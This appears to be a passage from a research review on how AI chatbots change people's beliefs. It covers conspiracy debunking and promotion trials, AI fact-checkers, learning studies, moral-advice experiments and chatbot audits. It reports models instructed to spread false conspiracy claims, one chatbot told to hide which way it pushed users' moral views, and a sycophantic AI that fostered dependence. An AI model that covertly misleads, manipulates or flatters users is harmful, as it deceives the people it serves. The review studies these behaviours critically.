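In the first two conspiracy studies, debunking and promotion moved average belief about equally far, but very large changes, such as 40 points or more, were more common after debunking. Debunking must therefore have moved many of the other participants less than promotion did. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found the same pattern in Study 4. One possible explanation is that a false theory sometimes has a decisive flaw. A person who learns of it may drop the theory completely, whereas no single suggestive fact can make an uncertain person sure that the theory is true.

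The effects of promotion were also easy to reverse. For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected everyone in the promoting group before participants left. Participants first read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and had to confirm they understood this. They then talked with a second AI, which had access to the full earlier conversation, including the first AI's instructions. It rebutted the first AI's false claims one by one. Afterwards, people typically believed the theory less than they had at the start of the study.

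This result is better than the warehouse fire research would suggest, since many people in that research kept relying on information after it was corrected. But the conditions for correction were close to ideal. People rarely learn within minutes that a source had instructions to mislead them, and a corrector rarely knows exactly what they heard. The written notice alone might have been enough, since people would discount an argument after learning that its source had been told to mislead them. In Study 4, the debunking group also talked with the correcting AI, and their belief stayed low. That suggests the correction removed misleading influence without undoing accurate influence, although GPT-4o did all the correcting and may tend to argue against conspiracy theories.

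Because the correction came immediately, nobody knows how long the promoted beliefs would have lasted. The 2024 experiments included a two-month follow-up, but there is no equivalent for false beliefs. Although the effects were equal after five minutes, the false beliefs might have faded within days as people encountered conflicting facts, or they might have lasted as long as the true ones. It would be hard to justify leaving people misled for two months to find out. Researchers could get part of the answer by having an AI argue for harmless false claims, for instance about the history of an everyday object, and correcting them after a week.

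### What people would post

The clearest asymmetry was in what people were willing to say publicly. In Study 4, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in favor of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2.

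Promotion was much less effective than debunking. The share of participants who would post in favor of the theory rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. The share fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking shifted posts toward the AI's side about three times as much as promotion did.

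Costello, Pelrine and colleagues see this as a truth advantage in what people share. That may be too generous, because conspiracy theories are embarrassing as well as usually false, and people might keep quiet about one they have come to believe to avoid looking gullible. The researchers raise this possibility themselves, and one of their results supports it. Debunking made people less willing to share the theory even when it had not changed their belief. If reputation is the cause, people would also be reluctant to share true claims that sound absurd. A good test would be to have an AI argue that the CIA really did run secret mind-control experiments, and see whether people who come to believe it are willing to post about it.

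Whatever the cause, the reluctance could slow the spread of false beliefs, but it doesn't help the person who now holds one. The posts were also imaginary, so actual posting might differ.

### Whether listeners notice

If people could sense that an AI was misleading them, they should rate it lower. The four studies provide contradictory evidence on this. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues report in their abstract and discussion that the promoting group found the AI more informative and more collaborative than the debunking group did, and trusted AI more afterwards. But in their pooled analysis of all four studies, the debunking group rated the AI 0.23 standard deviations higher overall and trusted AI 0.09 standard deviations more.

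The pooled analysis covers only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, and its overall score includes how impartial the AI seemed, which might explain some of the conflict. One of the passages might also have the groups reversed. Until the researchers clear this up, it would be a mistake to cite the studies as evidence that people prefer an AI that misleads them, or that people notice when it does. The pooled difference is small and did not depend significantly on how many of the AI's claims were false.

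People who trusted AI more at the outset changed their beliefs more, whether the AI was promoting or debunking a theory, while people who used AI often changed theirs less. A chatbot that gains trust by being right about one theory could therefore be more persuasive when it is wrong about another.

A chatbot's manner can also increase trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people put more trust in a more conversational chatbot, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for verifying its answers made people more skeptical. If reliable, such tools would partly make up for people's inability to check facts during a conversation.

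### One AI checking another

The same caveat applies to the experiments, because most of their evidence about accuracy comes from an AI checker. The conspiracy studies used Perplexity's Sonar Pro, a model with web search. It scored more than 127,000 claims, too many to check by hand, and its verdicts had tracked those of professional fact-checkers in earlier work.

Other studies give reason for some caution. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 15 models could reproduce the verdicts that PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, had given to about 6,000 claims on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the models by F1, which is 1 if a model assigns every verdict correctly and falls toward 0 as it misses cases or mislabels them. Without web search, standard models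 scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models, apparently because they rarely found relevant sources.

Scores rose to as much as 0.90 when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was almost always among those supplied, so the models needed to do little more than find the verdict and copy it. Search could offer a similar shortcut, since the GPT-4o version with search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers. These models date from early 2025 or before, and Sonar Pro was not among them, so the scores are weak evidence of how well today's checkers perform. But even a newer checker can't find an article about a detail that a chatbot invented a minute ago, because nobody has written one.

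Professional fact-checkers are also an imperfect standard. In *@Grok Is This True?*, a study of fact-checking requests on the social network X, human fact-checkers agreed with one another on 64.0% of a sample of 100 posts. They agreed with Perplexity's bot on 57.7% and with Grok on 54.5%. The two bots agreed with each other on 52.6% of the posts both had rated, and on 13.6% one called a claim true and the other false.

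Errors of this size could not explain the gap between GPT-5.2, with 3.6% of its claims false, and Gemini, with 88.6%. They matter more for smaller gaps, such as the one between 26.5% and 11.8% in Study 1, especially if the checker errs more on one side. It might be too harsh on an AI promoting the theory, scoring a true detail too low because mainstream sources reject the theory. It might also be too lenient, giving a middling score to an invented detail that it can neither confirm nor refute. Only scores below 40 counted as false, so an invented detail that scored 50 would not.

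It is also unclear which statements a checker can judge. A referee raised this problem in the published peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), in which Lin and colleagues used a similar method in election experiments. For example, a chatbot's statement that Trump managed the country's COVID response effectively could be a factual claim or an opinion. In the conspiracy studies, the researchers removed vague generalities, inferences and value judgments before checking. This makes the scores more meaningful, but it also excludes the statements an AI can use to turn true facts into a false conclusion.

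A checker that scores claims one at a time misses omissions, so the researchers could also give a random sample of whole conversations to specialists who know the theory discussed. The specialists would judge what a reader was likely to conclude from each conversation and list any omitted facts that would have changed that conclusion.

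## Tests of what people can judge without the AI afterwards

Few people who talk with a chatbot have a specialist to point out what it omitted, so what they can work out for themselves afterwards matters a lot. The grasp test is whether they can explain, defend and extend their new view alone. Only a few experiments have measured anything like this, and in most of them the AI supplied information or checked news rather than debunking conspiracy theories.

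### Four weeks of judging news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 adults in the US and UK for four weeks. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants looked at four news headlines with images, two real and two fake, and judged which were real. They then discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which could search the web and had instructions to persuade anyone who was wrong. Finally, they judged four new items without help.

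Talking with the AI raised accuracy by an average of 21.3 percentage points. The AI was unusually reliable because the researchers had tested it on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right answer kept it in nearly 99%.

However, accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks on fake items but barely changed on real ones.

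These results are compatible with the debunking trials, because correcting a belief and building discernment are different outcomes. To correct someone's belief that a photo of a riot is real, an AI only has to explain what is wrong with that photo. Discernment means being able to judge the next photo, which may have a different flaw or none. Grasp requires more than a corrected belief but less than discernment. Someone might understand why a rod explains the flag on the moon, and defend the point to a friend, but still believe a fake picture of a riot. The decline therefore counts mainly against the hope that these dialogues teach people to think more critically in general, which the small drop in belief in other conspiracy theories in 2024 had encouraged.

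The study could also have shown whether the corrections themselves lasted. In weeks 2 and 4, participants judged two items from the previous session again without help, but the researchers left those answers out of the analysis.

### Dependence, fatigue or harder items

Rani and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign of dependence. They think people learned to trust the AI to check the news and became less vigilant themselves. But, as they acknowledge, the study had no comparison group that did the same task without AI, so the decline could have other explanations.

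Fatigue is the most serious of these. The unaided test came last in a 40-minute session, after about 36 rounds of conversation, and the two repeated items made it longer in weeks 2 and 4. By the third session, people may also have been bored. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had talked with the AI that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance. If people had lost the ability to spot fakes, they should have done clearly worse at the start of a session too. Rani and colleagues say that fatigue may have contributed and that people seemed to recover somewhat between sessions.

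It isn't even clear that accuracy declined faster at the end of sessions than at the start. The estimated declines were 7.7 points per two weeks at the end and 3.5 at the start, each with a standard error of 2.2 points, so chance could easily produce a gap that size.

Fatigue may explain why people did worse on fake items but not on real ones. Spotting a fake means searching for a flaw, and a tired person who doesn't bother to search will probably accept the item as real. The result would count against fatigue if tired people clicked at random, because they would then have done worse on real items too.

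Differences in item difficulty could also have produced the decline. Each person judged only four new items per test, so a fall of 15.3 points amounts to about 0.6 fewer correct answers. The researchers selected items at random from a pool of 49, which should balance difficulty if everyone drew from the whole pool each time. But the paper doesn't make clear whether they set aside different items for different sessions. If they did, a harder batch of fakes in week 4 would look the same as a loss of skill. Their statistical model adjusted for differences between people but not between items.

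Dropout is a less likely explanation. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 left early and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks. But they compared the remaining 67 people's scores with the same people's earlier scores, so a change in who took part could not have caused the decline.

The study is therefore only weak evidence that talking with an AI makes people worse at spotting fakes, but stronger evidence that these conversations didn't make them much better at it. The confidence interval for accuracy at the start of a session excludes an improvement of more than 1.7 points, although boredom could have hidden some learning.

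Participants' own impressions don't establish whether their judgment without the AI improved. Rani and colleagues classified 27% of participants as having come to trust the AI during the study. One of these said in week 4 that the AI had taught them to compare sources, although the group as a whole had not improved. The paper also uses another participant's remark about being "fairly passive" as an example of both growing skepticism about the AI and growing dependence on it.

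The way the AI talks may affect how much people learn. Participants did better on fake items afterwards when the AI had asked guiding questions, such as which details they could verify, though their accuracy during those conversations was slightly lower. But the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies and several outcomes, and this association was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), so it may be due to chance.

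### Knowledge and understanding after using a chatbot

Chatbots have done better in tests of political knowledge. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues asked 1,147 UK residents to research two of four topics, such as immigration and climate change, with either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on all four topics before and after the research, so the topics they hadn't researched served as a comparison.

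Doing research made people believe true statements more and false ones less, and both tools worked about equally well. The estimated difference between the tools was 0.02, compared with an effect of 0.26 for doing research, although the data are compatible with a difference of up to half that effect. In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed, and neither instruction left users worse informed.

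The UK AI Security Institute, the government body behind the research, concluded that chatbots left people "better informed, not worse". That fairly describes what people believed minutes later, but asking them to rate statements does not test whether they understood the subject.

A trial with California voters came closer. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 people either the official voter guide to a ballot measure or a chatbot that answered questions from the guide. While they could still consult these sources, chatbot users answered 89% of the harder quiz questions correctly, compared with 76% for guide readers. Chatbot users were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer to those questions.

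About a week later, 1,169 of them took another quiz without either source. The chatbot group's advantage had disappeared, and both groups got about 66% right. Chatbot users had probably looked up many of their original answers without learning them, since in about a third of their exchanges with the chatbot they had just pasted in the quiz question. Ash and colleagues also asked participants to explain in writing how they intended to vote, and GPT-4 scored the quality of their reasoning from 1 to 10. The guide group averaged about 5, and the chatbot group did not differ significantly.

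People who had gone back to the chatbot during the week did better on the second quiz than other chatbot users, but their explanations were not significantly better. People who had gone back to the guide gave better explanations than other guide readers, but their quiz scores were no better. This would make sense if chatbots are better at giving people facts than at helping them understand an issue. However, people chose whether to go back, and those who did may already have differed from those who didn't.

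*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) provides stronger evidence of shallow learning, from seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People learned about a topic from either AI summaries or web links, then wrote advice about it for a friend. According to *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* (Science News Explores), AI users' knowledge was shallower by their own reports, human judges' assessments and text analysis, and in some tests both sources contained identical facts. In one experiment, 1,501 evaluators who didn't know where the advice came from rated the AI users' advice as less helpful and informative (infoDOCKET, *New PNAS Nexus journal article AI produces shallower knowledge than web search*, 2025).

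Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people learn by finding and combining sources, and an AI summary does this for them. A debunking dialogue also does most of the finding and combining, although it makes people state their own reasons first.

Other results are more favorable to AI. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two national survey experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, in which people learned about as much from ChatGPT as from Google, and using ChatGPT improved their comprehension of what they had researched. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that linked the use of language models in education with gains in knowledge and higher-order reasoning. So an AI can probably help people understand a subject. But students usually practice what they learn and return to it later, while someone in a debunking trial has a single conversation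 lasting a few minutes.

### Doubting the chatbot

People who can't judge a subject by themselves also have trouble noticing when a chatbot gets it wrong. Liao and Sundar found that people trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational, even when it is wrong. McVerry reports that their experiment involved 477 people who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

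Liao and Sundar also varied how much the system encouraged people to check its answers. Some participants saw only an icon warning of possible errors, while others had a verification button that they either had to click or could ignore. The icon alone didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

People who chose to click may already have had doubts. Because the chatbot was always wrong, the experiment also can't show whether checking helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or just makes them more suspicious of both.

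### What the debunking trials left out

None of the debunking trials seems to have tested people's understanding. In the follow-ups, researchers collected only ratings and opinions. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues asked for explanations "in just a sentence or two", and only immediately after the conversation. In one of the political experiments, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the researchers measured learning by asking people how much they had learned.

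A trial on misconceptions about psychology shows why such self-reports are not enough. For *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) recruited 375 people who believed claims such as that we use only 10% of our brains. Some discussed their strongest misconception with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, others read a textbook-style passage about it, and a control group chatted with the AI about something else. Immediately afterwards, belief in the misconception was 9.8 points lower in the dialogue group than in the textbook group. Two months later, the difference was 8.1 points and no longer statistically significant. Corbett and Tangen say the advantage had diminished, but it may hardly have shrunk.

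The dialogue group was also 13 points more confident in its understanding of the topic than the textbook group, but neither group had to explain anything. The control group was just as confident about topics such as cats and dogs. Belief in other misconceptions fell no more in the dialogue group than in the other two groups, so there was no sign of a more general skill.

Nobody appears to have checked whether, months later, people can still give the reasons that changed their minds, answer an argument they haven't heard before, or apply those reasons to a new case.

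### A follow-up that would test grasp

Researchers could test all of this by contacting people again two months after one of four experiences: a debunking dialogue, an article with the same facts, a bare statement from an AI that the theory is false, or an unrelated chat. Before rating the theory again, participants would write down the best case against it without using AI or a search engine. Graders who didn't know each person's group would look for the decisive reasons and an explanation of why they matter. For the moon landing, an answer would get full marks for explaining that the flag had a rod along the top, so it could stick out without wind, but no marks for saying only that "experts have debunked it."

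Participants would then read a new argument for the theory, such as the claim that no stars are visible in photographs from the moon, and write a reply. Few people know enough about photography to explain that the exposures were too short to capture faint stars, so graders should also give credit for asking what a camera could have recorded. The researchers would give participants the full answer before they left.

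The test should use two new cases, one false and one true, so that people can't do well by rejecting every conspiracy theory. Someone who has understood the argument about keeping secrets should see that it counts heavily against a faked moon landing, which would have involved thousands of people, but much less against the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, which involved far fewer people and eventually came to light.

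Comparing the groups would matter more than the raw scores, because people forget the reasons for much of what they learn from any source. If the dialogue group could explain the case no better than people who had heard only a verdict, its remaining change in belief would look unearned, even if people had weighed the arguments carefully at the time. If the dialogue group did as well as people who had read the article, the AI would at least be no worse than an ordinary way of learning the same facts.

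The follow-up could also test what sustains the belief, which is what matters for deference on Howell's definition. After the other tasks, the researchers could truthfully tell half the dialogue group that the AI had instructions to argue against their theory whether or not it was true, then ask everyone to rate the theory again. This news should greatly weaken a belief that rests on the AI's opinion and have less effect on one that rests on the rod in the flag. The latter might still weaken somewhat, since many people would have only the AI's word that there was a rod.

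## Experiments on moral views

The truth test is difficult to apply to moral views because moral disagreements, like many about policy, can remain when people agree on all the facts. By contrast, a person who has only an AI's word that the flag on the moon had a rod can check a photograph. The other three tests still apply, and Hills's and Howell's objections to deference bear directly on these experiments.

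### Facts, principles and weight

One argument against eating meat from factory farms has three premises. The farms make animals suffer a great deal, most people can eat well without the meat, and it is wrong to support a practice that causes great suffering when one can easily avoid doing so. The first two are factual and the third is a moral principle. Someone might also accept the principle but give animal suffering so little weight that the pleasure of a steak outweighs it.

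An AI could change a person's conclusion at any of these points. It could describe how breeding sows live, argue that suffering matters whoever feels it, or ask whether the person would accept the same treatment of a dog. A fact-checker could assess only the description of the sows' lives.

Experiments often leave it unclear whether people changed their moral principles or only their factual beliefs. In *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption* (Karakaş and Jaeger, 2025), 101 people talked briefly with ChatGPT-4o about eating meat. Afterwards, they were less committed to eating meat and believed less strongly that eating it is necessary and natural, but they believed just as strongly that it is normal and nice. Whether people need meat is mostly a factual question, so some participants may have learned about nutrition without changing their moral principles. The study also had no control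 group, so some of the reported change may have been due to politeness.

In *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, 1,949 Americans divided $1 between their favorite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation. Compared with a control conversation, a dialogue in favor of the foundation raised donations to it by 45.9%, and a single message raised them by 28.7%. People may have given more because they learned how much good the foundation does, or because they came to care more about distant strangers. The dialogue also shifted moral attitudes, so new facts may not explain the whole effect.

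### Advice with and without reasons

Philosophers' dilemmas avoid this ambiguity by fixing the facts in advance. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge to block it, which will kill the stranger. Since the outcomes are given, an argument about the case should mostly concern principles and their weight.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers showed people one of these answers and then asked for their own judgment. In the footbridge dilemma, the majority view depended on which answer people had read. About 80% said they would have judged the same way without the advice. But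 the judgments people thought they would have made without it also differed according to the advice they had read, so many of them must have underestimated its influence.

That experiment could not show whether people followed the arguments or just the verdict. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the same researchers tested this by deleting the argument from some answers. They also told some participants that the advice came from a "moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT. The table shows how many of the 1,269 participants thought it right to push the stranger.

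| Advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, verdict only | 78% | 19% |

Adding an argument to ChatGPT's advice made no detectable difference to its influence, though it apparently made the advice seem more plausible. Among people who followed the advice, those who had read an argument rated its plausibility 4.31 out of 6, compared with 3.49 for those who had read only the verdict. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas unpleasant, welcome any advice as a way out, and justify their choice afterwards.

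This result is almost the reverse of *Just the Facts* and closer to the experiment on unfamiliar headlines, where the AI's verdict accounted for most of the effect. The explanation may be the same, since few people have a settled opinion about whether to push a stranger off a bridge. People's existing views on a question may affect the result more than whether the question is a moral one.

The arguments were also short and came from the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, which the researchers said offered "not particularly deep arguments". The question already contains the main reason for pushing, that five lives are more than one, so a bare "yes" may have prompted people to supply the argument themselves. The experiment is good evidence that moral advice can work without stated reasons, but it doesn't show that better reasons would add nothing.

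Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's. The advice had no effect when it recommended taking a small reward immediately, and it had less influence on decisions based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence, while trust in AI made no difference. This fits the idea that people use advice to escape a difficult choice.

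When people choose an adviser, though, they seem to care about its reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers' answers to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. The researchers used a questionnaire to infer which choice and which reasons each person's values favored. One adviser shared the person's values but recommended the opposite choice. For someone who puts family first, it might recommend the promotion because the extra money would help them care for their children. Participants chose this adviser 40% of the time. About 30% of the time, they chose one that recommended the favored choice for other reasons.

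This counts against the idea that people only want a verdict or to hear that they are right. But Park and colleagues measured which adviser people preferred, and people may still change their minds out of deference to an adviser they prefer. People can also prefer advice that leaves out what they most need to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an AI that sided with users in personal conflicts made them less willing to repair those conflicts, yet they trusted it more than an AI that didn't. The agreeable AI was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

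People sometimes change their answer even after committing to it. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues asked 130 adults in Japan to judge the footbridge dilemma and a milder one, in which someone can pull a switch to divert the trolley toward one person. Participants then watched a recording of ChatGPT arguing for the opposite answer and read the argument aloud. Afterwards, 37% changed sides on the footbridge dilemma and 32% on the switch dilemma.

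There was no control group, and an experimenter reminded participants of their answer just before playing the reply, so some may have changed their answers even without the reply, or changed them to be polite. A small move from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as changing sides. Among the older participants, those who changed sides on the footbridge dilemma scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests. Some of them may have changed sides because they couldn't rebut the argument, rather than because they saw that it was right.

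### Two weeks after talking about morality

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that acts should be judged by their effect on overall well-being. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two AIs before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

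The researchers scored each person's leaning toward each theory separately. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring a large benefit, so utilitarianism permits it and deontology forbids it. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, and both theories forbid the act. The utilitarian score, U, is the share of low-benefit acts that the person rejects minus the share of high-benefit acts they reject. The deontological score is the share of high-benefit acts they reject, divided by 1 − U. Someone who rejects nine of the ten low-benefit acts and five of the ten high-benefit ones scores 0.4 for utilitarianism and 0.83 for deontology.

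Each AI moved people toward the theory it argued for. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological leaning and 0.98 in utilitarian leaning. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. The experiment had no group without an AI, but the AIs argued in opposite directions, so a general drift in people's answers could not have produced these differences.

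Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the arguments. This conclusion is too strong, because participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and may have remembered their previous answers. New dilemmas would have been a better test of understanding. The study also had no version of the AI that gave verdicts without reasons.

A second study, with 274 Americans, included a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. All participants then rated 11 proposed policies. Discussions with the deontological AI raised people's deontological scores, and people with higher scores were less willing to vote for each of the policies, including legal abortion, mandatory vaccination, gun restrictions and the death penalty. The utilitarian AI had no such indirect effect on policy support.

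It is odd that one moral theory would count against such varied policies, but Lyu and colleagues predicted this because they reasoned that people who worry about breaking moral rules prefer to leave things as they are. A simpler explanation is that the AI made people more willing to say no. Someone who rejects every act in every dilemma gets the highest possible deontological score, so the measure can't distinguish respect for moral rules from a habit of refusing. The policy result is also indirect, because it combines the AI's effect on the scores with a correlation between scores and votes. Such a result can appear even when the groups support the policies equally on average.

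The AI in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) fails the openness test because its instructions gave it a "neutral position" and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing. Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. For half the acts, people then had a five-minute chat in which the AI tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other acts, they chatted about something harmless.

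When the AI argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. The chats may have worked partly by changing what people imagined had happened. For instance, the instructions suggested raising motives and pressure from the situation, neither of which was in the one-sentence scenarios.

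The immediate effect is credible, but the lasting one is doubtful. The AI always pushed toward the middle of the scale, which is where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues found that ratings in the control condition that started above 5 also fell significantly over the two weeks, although nobody had argued about those acts. Some or all of the apparent lasting effect could therefore be drift. Participants also found both chatbots equally likable and convincing, and the researchers infer from this that they didn't notice the manipulation. Asking participants what they thought the AI was trying to do would have been a better test.

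### Four months after talking about kidneys

There is very little long-term evidence about AI dialogue on moral questions. Most experiments on these questions had no follow-up or stopped after two weeks. The longest follow-up appears to be in a master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), on whether people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. This question depends on facts, such as how many lives a market would save, and on principles, such as whether people may sell parts of their bodies.

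GPT-3.5 argued for legal kidney markets in a utilitarian, deontological, emotional or narrative style. People in a control group instead wrote a paragraph about their own view. Support rose by 0.65 points on a nine-point scale after utilitarian arguments and by 0.45 after deontological ones. The difference between the two could be due to chance. Emotional appeals and stories worked about as well as the more rational styles.

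Compared with the control group, the AI groups showed a significant change after one week, but not after seven or 18 weeks. At 18 weeks, support in the AI groups was 0.32 points above its starting level, while support in the control group had barely changed. Only 350 of the original 632 people were left by then, so the data are compatible with both no lasting effect and more than half of the effect lasting. The thesis's claim of long-term change relies on comparing the AI groups with their own starting level.

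Sheen also came closer to applying the grasp test than the debunking trials did. In a second study, on kidneys and free trade, participants had to write down a specific argument from the conversation a week later. How vividly they said they remembered the conversation predicted how much their attitudes had changed, but how accurately they remembered the argument did not. This suggests that accurate recall of the AI's reasons did not sustain the new attitudes. It doesn't prove that participants deferred to the AI, because people also forget good reasons.

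### A class on the ethics of eating meat

Human teaching is a useful comparison, partly because researchers have followed what students did afterwards. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer randomly assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and had a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant.

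The researchers then examined campus food receipts for 495 of the students. In the group that had studied meat, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while it stayed at 52% in the other group. Meat eating showed no sign of rising again during the two months of monitoring, according to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*. The students didn't know anyone was studying their purchases, as Scientific American reports, so they had no reason to order differently to please the researchers.

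A later study by the same researchers, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), found a similar change in purchases. Its 730 students read a philosophical argument for vegetarianism and discussed it, and half also watched a film with footage from factory farms.

Neither study shows that the argument itself caused the change. Students may have learned facts about farming, followed a teacher they respected, or wanted to fit in with classmates who had begun to order differently. But an hour or two of teaching changed what they ate for weeks, which is more than any of these AI experiments has shown.

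A change in stated views would be a poor substitute for such evidence. *Effectiveness of a theory informed documentary* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized experiment in which a 20-minute film about the harms of eating meat greatly changed what people intended to eat but not what they actually ate. Karakaş and Jaeger measured only attitudes and beliefs, so their participants may have gone on eating as much meat as before. To test whether an AI dialogue changes what people eat, researchers could replace the class discussion with one for some students, give others only the AI's verdict, and compare both groups' food receipts with those of students who had the ordinary class.

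## What chatbots say in ordinary use

In most experiments so far, a researcher decided which side the AI would take. In ordinary use, people usually ask their own questions about a conspiracy theory, a vaccine or a war, and they use a public chatbot with instructions from the company that runs it. Researchers audit these chatbots by sending several of them the same questions and scoring the replies. Audits bear mainly on the truth test, because they measure how often a chatbot is wrong when nobody has assigned it a side.

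### Questions about conspiracy theories

In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) put scripted questions about nine conspiracy theories to seven chat systems in November 2024. The systems were two versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Perplexity, and xAI's Grok-2 Mini in both its normal setting and a jokey "Fun Mode". Five were old theories about chemtrails, the Kennedy assassination, 9/11, Barack Obama's birthplace and the Great Replacement. The other four theories had appeared within the previous few months and included claims that Democrats controlled Hurricane Milton and that Donald Trump staged the attempt on his life.

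The questions were worded as a casually curious person might ask them. Some were neutral, and others assumed the theory was true, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" Coders checked each of roughly 630 replies for ten features. Two were protective: countering the theory with facts and pointing to reliable sources. Four were potentially harmful: presenting the theory as an equal alternative to the established account, taking no position, playing down the harm, and encouraging the user to look further into the theory. The other four were describing the theory, avoiding the question, showing empathy, and showing disapproval.

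The chatbots countered the theory with facts in 73% of replies to neutral questions and 78% of replies to leading ones, so on a first question they did not just go along with what the user seemed to believe. Perplexity gave facts and sources most consistently. Gemini often avoided the subject, answering 36 questions with a stock reply that it couldn't help with that right now. Grok more often treated the theory as one side of a debate, especially in Fun Mode. When asked about 9/11, it said it had debunked the "inside job" theory, then recommended a website that promotes the theory.

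The Kennedy assassination was the exception for every chatbot. The replies usually took no position, and some recommended books and documentaries by conspiracy theorists. FitzGerald and colleagues see this as a weakness, although they acknowledge some questions about the assassination are still open. Some hedging is correct on an open question, but their codes don't show whether a chatbot that hedged expressed as much doubt as the evidence supports.

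They also infer that companies build their safeguards selectively, concentrating on racist claims and on national traumas such as 9/11. Even Fun Mode, which hedged about almost everything, did not hedge about the claim that Israel was involved in 9/11, which supports this inference. But an audit can't show why a chatbot answers as it does, and the models may instead have learned from more debunking articles about some theories than others.

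### How often the answers are wrong

Chatbots do best on claims experts have already answered many times. According to *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently rejected eleven common vaccine myths, and medical experts found no substantial misinformation in their replies. But the replies were hard to read, and they became more complex when the user claimed to be convinced of the myth. The people who most need the explanation might therefore be less able to follow it, which matters for the grasp test.

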